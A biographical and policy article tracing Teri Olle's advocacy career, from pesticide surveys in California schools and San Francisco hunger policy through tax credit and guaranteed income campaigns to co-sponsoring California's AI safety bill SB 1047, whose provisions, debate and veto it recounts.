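# Teri Olle: from economic justice advocacy to California's AI laws

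## Who Teri Olle is, and her early work on pesticides and hunger

Teri Olle is an American policy advocate who trained as a lawyer and leads Economic Security California, a group that campaigns for direct cash payments and against concentrated corporate power. She is more widely known for her part in two California bills on the safety of the most capable AI models: SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, and SB 53, which he signed in 2025. Before working on these bills, she spent about two decades on other causes, including pesticides in schools and hunger in San Francisco.

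### Her organisation, and what a bill's sponsor does

Economic Security California is the state branch of the Economic Security Project (ESP), a national nonprofit. Natalie Foster, Dorian Warren and Facebook co-founder Chris Hughes co-founded ESP and sit on its board, according to ESP's *Board of Directors* page. Economic Security Project (2024) announced the California branch on 30 January 2024 with Olle as its director, and said the launch formalized more than seven years of work in the state. The branch's first-year agenda covered guaranteed income (regular cash payments that people can spend however they choose), tax policy, antitrust and AI.

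The branch is small and hard to separate from its parent. *A bold economic agenda for the Golden State*, the branch's own page on the Economic Security Project (ESP) site, lists seven team members, all of whom also appear on the national staff list. On the same page, the branch supports "public options", goods or services that government provides alongside private sellers, and gives the example of CalRx, California's programme to produce affordable medicines. It also calls for publicly developed AI. The page gives Olle's title as Vice President, Economic Security California. The newer national list gives it as Vice President of States Strategy, and since ESP also has a branch in Illinois, her role has probably widened beyond California.

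The legislature's records also use the name Economic Security California Action (ESCAA). This is the branch's advocacy arm, which co-sponsored SB 53. American campaign groups often split in two because of tax law. A charity under section 501(c)(3) of the federal tax code can offer donors a tax deduction, but it may do only limited lobbying and may not support or oppose candidates for office. A social welfare organisation under section 501(c)(4) may lobby without limit to further its purpose and do some electoral work, but its donors generally get no deduction. The word "Action" suggests that ESCAA is a 501(c)(4) and that Economic Security California is on the charitable side. This is an inference from common practice, because neither the launch announcement nor the branch's page gives the legal form of either body. ESP has a similar national arm, Economic Security Project Action, which published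 a YouGov poll on California's AI safety bill in September 2024, while Newsom was deciding whether to sign it.

CalMatters, a nonprofit newsroom that runs a database of the legislature's proceedings, groups these bodies together in its *Economic Security Project Action*. Its staff use judgement to link organisations because the government records have no common identifier for them. One entry in the group reads "Economic Security California Action (co-source)". In bill analyses, California's legislative staff use "source" for what others in Sacramento call a sponsor.

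In California, a bill's sponsor is an outside organisation that formally backs it. The legislator who introduces the bill, who would be called its sponsor in Congress, is its author. Sponsors often bring the author the idea or a first draft, then help to negotiate amendments, gather letters of support and find witnesses for committee hearings. They have no vote, and the author has the final say over what to put forward. Olle has done some of this work in person. CalMatters' *Terry Olle*, a page that misspells her first name, lists her as testifying at three hearings on SB 53 between July and September 2025. But the sponsor is the organisation, not Olle, and its sponsorship doesn't show which person wrote which clause.

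### Pesticides in California's schools

Olle graduated from the University of Wisconsin–Madison and has a law degree from the University of Chicago, according to a short speaker's biography in Asset Funders Network's *Guaranteed Income* (2023), the programme for an event that April. The biography doesn't date either degree. It describes over 20 years of advocacy on food security and hunger, environmental health, and women's representation in politics, but doesn't name an employer for any of the three.

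If we count back from 2023, she must have started by about 2003. The earliest publication that appears to be hers is *"P" Is for Poison* (Teresa M. Olle, 2000), which examined pesticide use in California's schools. The report was written for the CALPIRG Charitable Trust, the research arm of the California Public Interest Research Group (CALPIRG), a consumer and environmental organisation. It was part of a series from Californians for Pesticide Reform, a statewide coalition.

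Olle surveyed the state's 15 most populous school districts, which taught over 1.5 million pupils, roughly a quarter of California's public school children. Thirteen districts answered, and all of them had used at least one of 42 particularly hazardous pesticides in the previous year. The library abstract describes the 42 as cancer-causing, which is probably too narrow. In a follow-up study, CALPIRG Charitable Trust's *Learning Curve* (2002), Corina McKendry compared the figure with a count that also included suspected carcinogens, substances toxic to reproduction or development, hormone disruptors and acute poisons.

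The survey also found that many districts did not track their pesticide use, keep records of it or tell parents about it, and that the quality of records varied greatly among those that did. Olle recommended that policymakers end the use of cancer-causing pesticides in schools and that districts adopt policies to do the same. She also recommended that parents, teachers and pupils ask what their schools were spraying and take part in decisions about pest control. An appendix provided a model policy for integrated pest management, which relies on prevention, sanitation and physical barriers and uses chemicals only as a last resort.

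The survey leaves no doubt that such products were in common use in large districts, because all thirteen districts reported using them and had little reason to exaggerate their own use. But the headline figure counts products, not the quantity that schools sprayed or the dose that any child received. It also cannot show that the pesticides caused the childhood cancer and asthma that the report discusses.

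Teresa M. Olle is very likely the same person as Teri Olle, but this is an inference, as no published source explicitly connects the two names. Teri is a common short form of Teresa, the surname is rare, and both names belong to an advocate working on environmental health in California. The timing also fits the biography's "over 20 years". Teri Olle told an interviewer in about 2017 that her earlier environmental health work had included "some agriculture-related issues", which would fit work on pesticides.

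*CALPIRG Reports Public Rarely Notified of Toxic Pesticide Use in Public Schools* (2000), a Democracy Now! item from 26 July, reported CALPIRG's finding that schools rarely told parents, pupils or teachers when they used toxic pesticides, and noted that no statewide rule required them to. The item does not name the CALPIRG report or its author, so it may refer to Olle's study or to another. Two months later Governor Gray Davis signed Assemblymember Kevin Shelley's Healthy Schools Act, a law on pesticide use in schools, which took effect in January 2001.

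The Act is a right-to-know law. School districts must send parents a yearly list of the pesticides they expect to use, let parents register for notice before each application, and post warning signs near treated areas before and after spraying. The state's Department of Pesticide Regulation must offer districts training in less toxic methods. The Act does not require districts to use less pesticide, as the Los Angeles Times noted in *Pesticides Still Pose a Risk to School Kids, Group Says*. It addressed the lack of information that Olle had described, but not her main request, an end to the most dangerous products. There is no evidence that she or her report brought the Act about. The report and the Act date from the same year and concern the same subject, but CALPIRG was one member of a wider coalition.

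McKendry's follow-up on the law's first year found that by late January 2002, a third of the 15 districts had still not met the Act's requirements on notifying parents. The number of hazardous active ingredients had risen from 42 to 54, but the first figure covered products districts reported using, while the second also included products they listed only as possible. Beyond Pesticides, in *California Healthy School Act's Requirements Provide a More Accurate Picture*, attributed part of the new figure to the Act's reporting rules, so the rise may owe more to better disclosure than to heavier spraying. Oakland had meanwhile joined Los Angeles and San Francisco in adopting a strong pest management policy.

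Acknowledgements in other reports show that Olle worked on the issue for at least two years. *Poisoned Schools*, a March 2001 report from the national campaign Child Proofing Our Communities, thanks "Teresa Olle (California Public Interest Research Group)" among its contributors. McKendry thanked her for editorial comments in 2002, again listing her affiliation as CALPIRG.

### Hunger policy in San Francisco and Marin

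After a gap of about a decade in the public record, Olle next appears at the SF-Marin Food Bank, which supplies food to several hundred charities and pantries in San Francisco and neighbouring Marin County. She described the job in an undated interview with Food Tank, a nonprofit that publishes on food and farming. The interview most likely appeared in May 2017, because Food Tank's *Interviews* page lists it directly above an article previewing a fair scheduled for 19 to 21 May (Food Tank, 2017).

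Olle first worked at the food bank on a project to improve school meals, which she said combined her professional experience in advocacy with a personal interest in public schools. By May 2015 she was Director of Policy and Advocacy. That month, in *Moving Up the Ladder*, her slides for a food bank conference, Olle (2015) described a team that had grown from one person to three during 2014. Much of its work was on CalFresh, California's version of the federal food stamp programme, and on making the offices that run it work better for applicants. She listed state and federal legislative agendas under "areas of growth", which suggests that lobbying in Sacramento was still fairly new to the team.

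She also chaired San Francisco's Food Security Task Force. The Board of Supervisors, the city's legislature, created the task force in 2005 to advise it on hunger, and in 2013 the board set a goal of a hunger-free San Francisco by 2020. The task force's fifteen members came from city departments, the school district, a university hospital and charities such as Meals on Wheels. They assessed needs and drew up policy recommendations and budget proposals, but had no power to spend money. The task force no longer exists. According to a notice on its profile of one member, *Guillermo Reece*, it has been inactive since 29 June 2026.

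Olle's main complaint as chair was that the city had a target but no reliable way to measure progress toward it. In *Food Security Screening in San Francisco*, Olle (2017) told a forum on CalFresh that "what gets measured gets done" and described the gaps in the data. The California Health Interview Survey, the main statewide source, asked only people below 200% of the federal poverty level about food. Its results were unstable for smaller groups and averaged over several years. City agencies each used their own metrics. None of these measures recorded how much people depended on food pantries, so a family that ate adequately only because of a weekly bag of groceries could look the same as one that needed no help.

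She proposed a standard set of questions that every clinic, department and charity could add to its existing forms. The set would combine a short or longer version of an existing validated screening tool with one question about reliance on the food safety net. She noted that wording this question was the hardest part. The results would still not describe the city's whole population, because they would cover only people who came into contact with a service. An advantage of the plan was that it offered the mayor and supervisors a concrete step that required no new money.

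The food bank had its own measure, an annual analysis called Missing Meals. It estimates the number of meals that low-income residents need in a year and subtracts the meals in Olle's categories: those that households could buy with the income they might be expected to spend on food, those that public programmes such as CalFresh and school meals provide, and those that charities provide. SF-Marin Food Bank's *"Missing Meals" in SF and Marin* (2019) reports that some 240,000 people in the two counties lived below 200% of the poverty level. At three meals a day for a year, they needed 263 million meals. Household income and government programmes together covered about 179 million and charities 49 million, which left 35 million meals, or some 13% of the need, unaccounted for.

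A "missing" meal is thus the remainder in a calculation, and nobody has observed a person going without it. Olle acknowledged this to Food Tank: "We do not guess as to how people actually find those meals." The aim was to show the overall size of the gap and where people were "presumably making really hard choices". A small error in the assumption about household spending would change the result a good deal. The analysis also leaves out families above 200% of the poverty level, the same cut-off that she criticised in the state survey, and with rents as high as San Francisco's, some of those families surely struggle to buy food.

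The gap shrank from 62 million meals in 2013 to 43 million in 2016 and 35 million in 2017, according to SF-Marin Food Bank's *Missing Meals Report* (2019). The food bank credited a rise in charitable meals and a fall in the number of poor residents. Between 2015 and 2017 charities added only about one million meals a year, while the low-income population fell by 26,000, which by the food bank's formula removes some 28 million meals from the total need (along with whatever food those people had been getting). The figures don't show whether those people had become better off or had moved somewhere cheaper, so they are not enough to credit the decline to policy, Olle's included.

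By 2019 the gap had fallen to 17.1 million meals, according to SF-Marin Food Bank's *Updates to our Ongoing Research on Persistent Hunger*. The food bank's *Hunger* page puts the shortfall at 5% of needed meals in San Francisco and 16% in Marin. On this measure, the city came fairly close to its 2020 goal before the pandemic but did not reach it.

Some of Olle's work at the food bank already concerned money more than food. She worked with a coalition to raise payments under Supplemental Security Income, a federal benefit for people who are old, blind or disabled and have very little income. She pointed out that the payment was below the poverty line and was all that many recipients had to live on. Asked what kept her working for systemic change, she said, "Basic drive for fairness. We can do better." She advised readers to give money and time to organisations in the field and to press elected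 officials on public policy.

Her work on women's representation in politics is the hardest part of her career to place, since the 2023 biography gives no organisation or year for it. She did not mention it when she told Food Tank how she came to food policy, which is weak evidence that it came after the food bank, though the question gave her little reason to bring it up. By 2023 she was ESP's California campaign director, working on tax credits and guaranteed income.

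## Campaigning for cash payments and tax credits, to 2023

Olle had moved from the food bank to ESP by 22 February 2022, when Economic Security Project Action (2022) published her statement on a state tax credit bill and gave her title as California Campaign Director. She had probably started earlier, but there is no public start date. Her last dated appearance for the food bank was in 2017, so she could have changed jobs at any point in almost five years. ESP's best-known work in California began during that period, but no published source connects her to it.

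Olle's job was to get more cash to people with low incomes. According to the Asset Funders Network biography, by April 2023 she was trying to expand California's tax credits for low earners and make them easier to claim. She was also promoting guaranteed income in the state and campaigning to renew a federal credit for parents.

### How California's credits work

The California Earned Income Tax Credit (CalEITC) is a payment to people who work but earn little. California created it in 2015 and modeled it on a similar federal credit. It is refundable, which means the state subtracts the credit from any income tax a person owes and pays out the rest in cash.

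The credit depends on earnings and the number of children. Under the state Franchise Tax Board's *2025 Instructions for Form FTB 3514 California Earned Income Tax Credit Booklet*, a parent of two at first gets about 34 cents for each dollar earned. The credit peaks when earnings reach about $9,800, then shrinks, and runs out at about $32,900. CalEITC4Me's guide for claimants, *What is the EITC?*, lists a maximum of $3,339 for a worker with two children but only $302 for a worker with none.

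The Young Child Tax Credit gives a family with at least one child under six up to $1,189, regardless of how many young children it has. Families with incomes up to $27,425 can receive the full amount, and parents with no earnings have been able to claim it since 2022.

A single mother who earned $3,000 in 2025, had no other income and has two children, aged four and eight, would receive a CalEITC of $1,012 and another $1,189 for her younger child, a total of $2,201. If she had earned $1,500, her CalEITC would have been $502. If she had earned nothing, she would have received only the $1,189. A worker without children who earned $3,000 would get $193.

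Most payments are small. The Franchise Tax Board's *Community Related Tax Preference Items* (2026) puts the average CalEITC for 2025 at $302, across 2.9 million tax returns. The average Young Child Tax Credit was $1,104, but only 346,000 returns claimed it.

California greatly enlarged the system in 2019, when it raised spending to $1 billion and introduced the Young Child Tax Credit, according to the Office of the Governor of California (2021). On its California page, Economic Security Project claims a part in "tripling" both the CalEITC and the Young Child Tax Credit that year, but the latter did not exist before 2019. In its 2024 launch announcement, the organization more accurately described the campaign as one to triple the CalEITC and create the Young Child Tax Credit. Neither account mentions Olle in connection with the campaign.

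### Why eligible families miss out

Californians must file a state tax return to get either credit, but many people with very low incomes are not legally required to file one. Olle was the contact for an ESP policy brief on this problem, *Full and equitable access to state tax credits* (2022). ESP estimated that nearly half a million Californians who received federal food stamps and qualified for the CalEITC were not getting it. Paperwork was part of the reason. In an analysis by the nonprofit Code for America, which ESP cited, 21% of filers could not provide the documents they needed to prove their earnings.

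ESP wanted the state to do more of the work, since its agencies already held much of the information. The Franchise Tax Board had tested this by estimating people's credits from other agencies' wage and benefit records, and its estimates were within $100 of the correct amount 68% of the time. ESP took the result as support for automatic payments. But about three quarters of recipients were getting less than $200, so a $100 error could be more than half of what the state owed them.

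A flat minimum credit would ease the problem, because the state would often need to know only that a person qualified, not exactly how much they had earned. ESP proposed a minimum of around $250. It also suggested that parents without earnings could simply declare that they had none, leaving the tax agency to check. In the longer term, it wanted to separate support for children from support for work. Every low-income worker would get the same kind of credit, with or without children, and families would get a separate allowance for each child regardless of earnings.

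Reminders have had some effect in the meantime. In February 2026 the Franchise Tax Board sent letters to 332,000 people who had not filed, and counted 60,000 returns claiming credits. Some of those filers would presumably have filed anyway. ESP has also worked with Los Angeles County on a pilot called Claim Your Cash, in which county officials refer families to free tax help.

### AB 2589 and the 2022 budget

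The minimum credit was already part of AB 2589, the bill that Olle's February 2022 statement supported. Its author, Assemblymember Miguel Santiago, a Democrat from Los Angeles, proposed to raise the minimum CalEITC from $1 to $255 and to make a one-time payment of $2,000 per child to tax filers who had made less than $30,000 in 2021. The Office of Assembly Member Santiago (2022) expected the bill to benefit about 5 million people, including 2 million children. Payments for 2 million children would have cost about $4 billion. The minimum credit would have cost up to $800 million a year if it had gone to the 3.1 million households that ESP Action expected.

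Olle presented the bill as a response to rising prices and the end of a more generous federal credit for parents. She noted that parents who had earned as little as $1 would qualify for the child payment. On cost, she argued that California was one of the richest states and had a discretionary surplus of nearly $21 billion. By May, Assembly Member Santiago, the bill's author, was citing a total surplus of $97.5 billion (Office of Assembly Member Santiago, *Assembly Member Santiago's Child Tax Credit Bill Hopes to Pass Appropriations Committee*, 2022).

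ESP Action supported the bill, as did groups such as Golden State Opportunity and United Ways of California. The bill's text (LegiScan, 2022) lists one senator as a coauthor, Scott Wiener, who later wrote the AI bills SB 1047 and SB 53. He and Olle were on the same side of a bill well before either became known for AI policy, though this does not show that they worked together in 2022.

The Assembly passed AB 2589 by 71 votes to none on 27 May, according to LegiScan's *CA AB2589* (2022). The bill then went to the Senate's Governance and Finance Committee and died there after Santiago cancelled its hearing on 28 June.

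By then lawmakers had addressed many of the same issues in the state budget. The version they passed on 13 June included the $255 minimum, a new credit for former foster youth and the extension of the Young Child Tax Credit to parents without earnings. In a statement published that day by Economic Security Project Action (2022), Olle welcomed the package and urged Newsom to sign it, but regretted that it left out support for homeless high school seniors.

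The minimum credit was dropped in the final negotiations. The tax bill that followed in late June contained the two other changes, but it changed only the rates at which the CalEITC shrinks, according to the Franchise Tax Board's *Bill Analysis* (2022). The state put much of its money into one-time rebates of up to $1,050, which Newsom called a "middle class tax rebate", as Fortune (2022) reported. Santiago probably cancelled his hearing because the budget had made his bill moot, though the legislative record doesn't include a reason.

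The campaign got part of what it wanted. Parents with no earnings gained a credit that remains in place, but the minimum CalEITC was still $1 in February 2025, when another assemblymember proposed raising it to $300, according to Prosper California's *On CalEITC's 10th Anniversary, Advocates & Legislators Celebrate Billions in Cash* (2025). ESP Action was still asking for a higher minimum in 2026. So many groups were involved that Olle's own contribution to the gains of 2022 is impossible to determine.

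### The federal Child Tax Credit

Olle's other tax campaign was for the expanded federal Child Tax Credit, which had already existed for a year. In 2021 Congress raised the credit from $2,000 per child to $3,000, or $3,600 for younger children. For the first time, parents with little or no income could also receive the full amount, according to the Public Policy Institute of California's *How the Expanded Child Tax Credit Reduces Child Poverty* (2021).

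The expansion then expired. In her statement on AB 2589, Olle said it had cut child poverty by 40% and sent $10 billion to Californians. California Policy Lab's *Expansion of Child Tax Credit Helped California Families*, a university study that linked benefit records to tax returns, found that about three in four children in the state's safety-net programmes received the larger credit. That is good coverage for a new benefit, but the lab had warned during 2021 that families who had not been filing taxes were most likely to miss out, the same weakness Olle's group criticised in the state credits.

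Sources give little detail on what she did to bring the expansion back. The 2023 biography describes her as fighting for it, and in June 2022 Economic Security Project Action joined 40 racial justice organisations in a letter to congressional leaders. The effort failed, and the California Budget Center later reported that millions of children in the state were still missing out because their families' incomes were too low.

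### Guaranteed income and the case against it

A guaranteed income goes further than these credits because it has no earnings test and usually doesn't require a tax return. Economic Security Project's *California Guaranteed Income Blueprint* (2024) includes state tax credits among the steps towards a national guaranteed income.

By April 2023 Olle was co-chair of the California Guaranteed Income Community of Practice. According to the San Francisco Treasurer, such groups let people who run or plan guaranteed income programmes share methods and research. That month she moderated a discussion on turning the state's pilots into lasting policy, with speakers from the state social services department, Los Angeles County and Mayors for a Guaranteed Income.

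A pilot in Stockton, a city in California's Central Valley, led to much of this activity. From 2019, ESP and the city's then mayor, Michael Tubbs, ran a programme that gave 125 randomly selected residents $500 a month for two years. Participants were more likely to find full-time work and reported better mental health, according to Economic Security Project Action's *Direct Cash to Help Californians Weather the Affordability Crisis* (2026). More than 60 programmes have followed in California. One of them, a $35 million state pilot, pays $600 to $1,200 a month to nearly 2,000 people, mainly pregnant people and young adults leaving foster care.

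Cost is an obvious objection to doing this on a larger scale. ESP Action counts 1.5 million California workers living in poverty. Giving each of them Stockton's $500 a month would cost $9 billion a year, about seven times what the state's three credits paid out for 2025. Olle's argument from the 2022 surplus suited a one-time payment better than it would a permanent programme, which also needs money in years without a surplus. ESP Action now asks for a narrower permanent programme that would pay people when they are likely to run short of money, such as at the birth of a child, on release from prison or after losing a job to AI.

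Critics also expect unconditional payments to make people work less. The best evidence for this is a randomised trial in Texas and Illinois that the economist Eva Vivalt and colleagues reported in 2024. They gave 1,000 people on low incomes $1,000 a month for three years and compared them with 2,000 people who got $50 a month. Those who got the larger payments worked one to two hours a week less on average, and the researchers found no improvement in the quality of their jobs.

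Economic Security California, ESP's state branch, takes the opposite view. Its *Guaranteed Income and Employment in California* (2026) argues that people with no savings cannot afford to miss a shift for a job interview, and that cash gives them time to find better work. It reports that participants in Stockton, Los Angeles and Oakland found full-time jobs at up to twice the rate of control groups. In Sacramento, 14.9% of participants started education or training, compared with 5.6% of the control group.

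These findings count against the idea that recipients stop working. But "up to twice" describes the best result, not a typical one, and the branch chose it from more than 30 evaluations to support its own policy. The pilots are also hard to combine. *Recent Guaranteed-Income Pilots Offer Lessons for Program Design and Implementation*, from the UC Davis Center for Poverty and Inequality Research, compared 105 of them and found wide differences in design, duration and evaluation methods. The evidence suggests that payments of this size reduce work slightly in some settings and may help people into jobs in others. It does not support the branch's general claim that guaranteed income increases full-time employment.

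### From campaign director to vice president

Olle was still California Campaign Director in February 2023, when Economic Security Project Action (2023) published her statement supporting penalties for price gouging by oil refiners. She held the same post in April, when she moderated the guaranteed income discussion. When the state branch launched in January 2024, she was Director of Economic Security California.

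At the launch, Economic Security Project said it wanted to apply its national research and organising to California's problems, and its president, Natalie Foster, argued that success there would help the organisation elsewhere. It did not explain why it chose that moment or that legal form. The advocacy arm was using the name Economic Security California Action by June 2024, when the group issued a statement on SB 333, another bill to provide a guaranteed income for homeless high school seniors.

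The date of her promotion to vice president is less clear. The advocacy arm still called her director in a press release of 8 April 2025 (Economic Security California Action, 2025) and in *California Legislature Advances Bills to Democratize AI Access* (2025), published on 29 August. She was vice president by 14 April 2026, when Economic Security California Action published its *Statement From Teri Olle on the Importance of Protecting Competition* (2026). ESP's staff pages also use the newer title but are undated, so she may have held it for some time before the press releases used it.

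## Entering AI legislation with SB 1047, 2023–2024

Olle's earliest known public statement on AI dates from 8 February 2024, nine days after Economic Security California launched. State Senator Scott Wiener had just introduced SB 1047, and the group's advocacy arm was one of its three sponsors. The other two were AI advocacy groups, while Olle's group came to the bill through its campaign against monopolies.

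### Why an anti-poverty group took up AI

On its California page, Economic Security Project blames "consolidated corporate power" for the high cost of groceries, care and prescription drugs. This power affects cash payments fairly directly, since a tax credit buys less when dominant sellers can raise their prices. Olle had campaigned on one such case in February 2023, supporting penalties for price gouging by oil refiners. ESP fears that AI will allow "further consolidation of entrenched power".

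The reason is that developers train advanced models in large data centres full of specialised chips, which few organisations can afford. Economic Security California Action (ESCAA) told legislators that Amazon, Google and Microsoft controlled access to both cloud computing and large models, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), a staff analysis for an April hearing. These companies also own businesses at other points in the supply chain. ESCAA argued that they could therefore give favoured firms better prices or deals, leaving independent start-ups at a disadvantage.

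Committee staff backed this up with figures from the Washington Post. Meta aimed to acquire 350,000 of the chips, while Stanford's Natural Language Processing Group had 68. In 2022 the technology industry produced 32 significant machine learning models and academics produced three.

The claim about the three companies is more accurate for computing than for models. Of the three leading models the analysis names, only Gemini Ultra came from one of those companies, Google. OpenAI and Anthropic made the other two, though both depended heavily on the big cloud companies for investment and data centres.

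ESP's remedy is a public option. Its president, Natalie Foster, proposed a publicly funded and publicly run computing network in *If California actually wants to lead on AI* (2025), a commentary for CalMatters. The network would serve researchers, government agencies and entrepreneurs who cannot afford private prices. It would supplement private providers and would not need to make a profit. Foster compared it to the Postal Service and public investment in broadband.

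The nearest Californian precedent on ESP's list is CalRx, the state's medicines programme, which ESP presents as a response to a dysfunctional market. A generic medicine stays the same for years, so a state can undercut a dominant seller by supplying it at cost. But chips go out of date quickly, so a public cluster would need regular new spending to remain useful. It would also be small by industry standards. Foster cited New York's Empire AI, a $400 million university consortium, but SB 1047 dealt with models that cost over $100 million each to train. A cluster of that size could help researchers and small firms substantially without threatening the largest companies' position.

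ESP also helped develop the California Antimonopoly Table, a network of organisations that campaign against corporate concentration. The Table matters more as a base of allies than as a precedent for public computing. California Compute's *Kat Phan*, a profile of an ESP researcher on a pro-CalCompute coalition's website, connects the network's work on Big Tech with the group's campaign for public AI.

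### Who proposed CalCompute, and who sponsored the bill

Plans for CalCompute, a public computing cluster, predate SB 1047. Wiener proposed the cluster by name in September 2023 in SB 294, an outline bill he published to gather comments. His announcement, *Senator Wiener Introduces Safety Framework in Artificial Intelligence Legislation*, described a cluster at California's public universities for AI researchers and smaller developers. It credited an earlier Stanford proposal for a National Research Cloud and did not mention Olle or her organisation.

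Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, gave a different account in *SB 1047 our side of the story*, which draws mostly on anonymous supporters of the bill. He wrote that Economic Security Project Action came up with CalCompute, and that someone had "apparently" struck a deal to merge its wish list with the AI safety groups'. SB 294 counts against this, because it already combined safety rules with CalCompute. ESP could have suggested the cluster to Wiener before September 2023, but no published evidence shows that it did. On the available record, Wiener was the first to propose CalCompute publicly, and he took the idea from Stanford.

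Olle's group then helped develop the bill. In March 2024, Politico's *As Congress stalls on AI regulation, sweeping California proposal would set benchmark* (He, 2024) described how the sponsors divided the work. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund had the most input on the safety rules, Economic Security California worked mostly on CalCompute, and Encode Justice, a youth-led coalition, focused on advocacy and lobbying.

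ESCAA was a formal sponsor of SB 1047 from the start. Its press release, *Landmark CA legislation would create 'public cloud' allowing equitable AI access* (2024), called it a co-sponsor on the day Wiener announced the bill. The Senate committee's summary did the same, although the list of supporters at the end of that analysis gives the sponsor as Economic Security Project Action, probably because staff treated the two affiliates as one. A later California State Assembly analysis again names ESCAA. The group must have joined by early February 2024, possibly after SB 294 came out. Its absence from the announcement of SB 294 is only weak evidence for this, because that announcement named no sponsors.

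### What SB 1047 required

The final bill applied to models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10^26 calculations to train. Wiener told the Senate committee that the largest models so far had probably used about 10^25, a tenth as many. The bill also covered versions of these models that another developer had spent more than $10 million adapting.

SB 1047 was meant to prevent disasters it called "critical harms." These included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that do at least $500 million of damage. They also included harm of similar scale caused by a model acting on its own in ways that would be crimes if a person did them.

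Before training such a model, a developer would have had to write a safety and security protocol, protect the model from theft and make sure it could shut the model down. Before release, it would have had to test whether the model could cause or enable a critical harm and take reasonable care to prevent one. It could not have released the model if an unreasonable risk remained. From 2026, an outside auditor would have checked its compliance every year. The bill would also have protected employees who reported safety problems and let the state attorney general sue developers who broke the rules.

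The version that Olle's group first sponsored would also have set up a Frontier Model Division within the state's Department of Technology and required developers to certify some safety findings under penalty of perjury. Wiener removed both provisions in August 2024. He also dropped the attorney general's power to sue over negligent safety practices before a catastrophe occurred, KQED reported. The AI critic Gary Marcus told KQED that the bill had become "watered down" and that its value was mainly symbolic.

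One of the original bill's two provisions on market power required companies that sold access to the largest models or computing clusters to publish uniform prices, and banned them from discriminating unlawfully between customers. ESCAA's argument about Amazon, Google and Microsoft appears in the committee's analysis as a defence of this rule.

The other part was CalCompute. The Department of Technology would hire consultants to plan a state-owned cloud platform and its staffing. *SB 1047* gave the platform two purposes: research into the safe deployment of large models, and "equitable innovation". Olle's statements that year were almost entirely about the second purpose. She spoke of access for start-ups and academics, and of breakthroughs in medicine and disaster response, but not of safety research.

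The bill guaranteed no money for CalCompute, so the state could build it only if a later budget funded it, although private donations could contribute. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that supported SB 1047, warned the committee that such donations would probably come from the companies the bill regulated and could give them influence over the project. This was awkward for a group that wanted CalCompute as a counterweight to those companies. The cluster drew little opposition, and even the Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group that fought the bill, praised its inclusion.

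### How Olle argued for the bill

Olle presented SB 1047 chiefly as a way to open the AI market to newcomers. In her February statement she said that "a handful of corporate actors" dominated AI, and that people with brilliant ideas could not get the computing power to pursue them. She told He in March that she hoped to preserve the "lore of the scrappy garage startup". With a public cloud, a new company could build a model without a technology giant's approval.

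The Senate passed the bill by 32 votes to 1 on 21 May. In a statement that night from Economic Security California Action (2024), Olle said the vote had brought California closer to a future in which technology serves the public, "not just the interests and profits of a few powerful tech companies". She welcomed the bill's "sector-wide preventative safety measures" and said public demand for regulation had prevailed over heavy industry pushback. She also said CalCompute would help researchers, academics and start-ups "who do not have hundreds of millions to invest".

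After the Assembly vote in late August, Olle opened her statement with Big Tech's "outsized influence and unchecked power", according to *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, a release from Wiener's office. She added that California could "prevent serious harm without compromising our ability to innovate".

Olle made her most direct argument for acting early in an interview with Garrison Lovely for the socialist magazine Jacobin. *With Newsom's Veto, Big Tech Beats Democracy* quotes her comparing AI to the early years of social media, when "we blinked", and saying that society is still trying to repair the damage. Wiener had made the same comparison when he announced SB 294, so the argument was probably shared across the campaign.

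In these statements Olle refers to harm only in general terms. She does not mention biological weapons, attacks on infrastructure or loss of control over AI, the kinds of danger the bill's safety rules were written to address. Her fellow sponsors did mention such dangers. After the veto, Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund warned of "catastrophic threats to society", and Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice listed a disrupted financial system, a failed power grid and biological weapons. Nothing suggests that Olle doubted these risks. She supported the safety rules throughout, and because the sponsors divided the work, she had good reason to leave the subject to the others. But judging by her own statements, market power was her main concern.

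### The case against the bill

The Chamber of Progress, whose funders included Amazon and Apple, used the antimonopoly argument against the bill. It told the Senate committee that the bill favoured the largest existing models, and products built on them, over new ones, and so would strengthen the leading companies. CalChamber, California's main business lobby, later said the bill would have "stifled AI innovation".

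Wiener replied that only a handful of developers were training models that cost over $100 million, and that the vast majority of start-ups would have no new duties. Alexander pointed out that Google, Meta and OpenAI all opposed the bill, which would be odd if it had been designed to protect them. Their opposition makes a deliberate plot unlikely, but it doesn't fully answer the Chamber's point, because a rule can burden a large company and still burden a future competitor more.

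Developers of open-source AI, who publish models for anyone to download and modify, feared being held responsible for copies they could not control. The Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li argued in Fortune that the bill's penalties and restrictions on open-source work would harm innovation across the country, according to a Publicnow summary of the opponents' case. Supporters answered that the shutdown rule applied only to models under a developer's direct control. Assembly staff wrote that downloaded models would "not contain an immutable kill switch". That limit addressed the shutdown problem, but developers would still have had to consider what others might do with a modified copy.

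A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce said the bill's first version contained a catch-22, because a developer would have to judge a model safe before training it but could only judge it by training it. The Senate committee's staff found that this misread the text, which let a developer that could not yet rule out danger train a model if it put safeguards in place first. The staff agreed that some of the bill's standards were vague, and Wiener promised to clarify them.

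The Chamber of Progress also dismissed the disasters described in the bill as "speculative fiction". Committee staff pointed to a 2023 statement, signed by the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. The signatures show that leaders in the industry shared the concern, but they are not evidence of how large the risk is.

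OpenAI wanted Congress to regulate AI, to avoid what Fortune (2024) called a "patchwork of laws that vary by state". Supporters of SB 1047 said Congress would not act soon. Many companies had already promised the White House they would test their models, and The Nation (2024) argued that the bill would simply make such promises enforceable, through outside audits and protection for whistleblowers.

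### The veto

The legislature gave the bill final approval in late August, by 48 votes to 16 in the Assembly and 30 to 9 in the Senate. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. He agreed that California "cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe", according to California Compute, but objected to the bill's criteria for which models to regulate.

Newsom's first reason was that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller models might prove just as dangerous, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). Alexander replied that nobody wanted stricter rules for small models, and that opponents had spent months demanding the opposite. He overstated this a little, since the Chamber of Commerce's coalition had made Newsom's argument in April, when it complained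 that the bill ignored "small but malicious models". But the coalition cited this gap to oppose the bill, not to ask for a broader one, even though a gap in a law is usually a reason to extend it.

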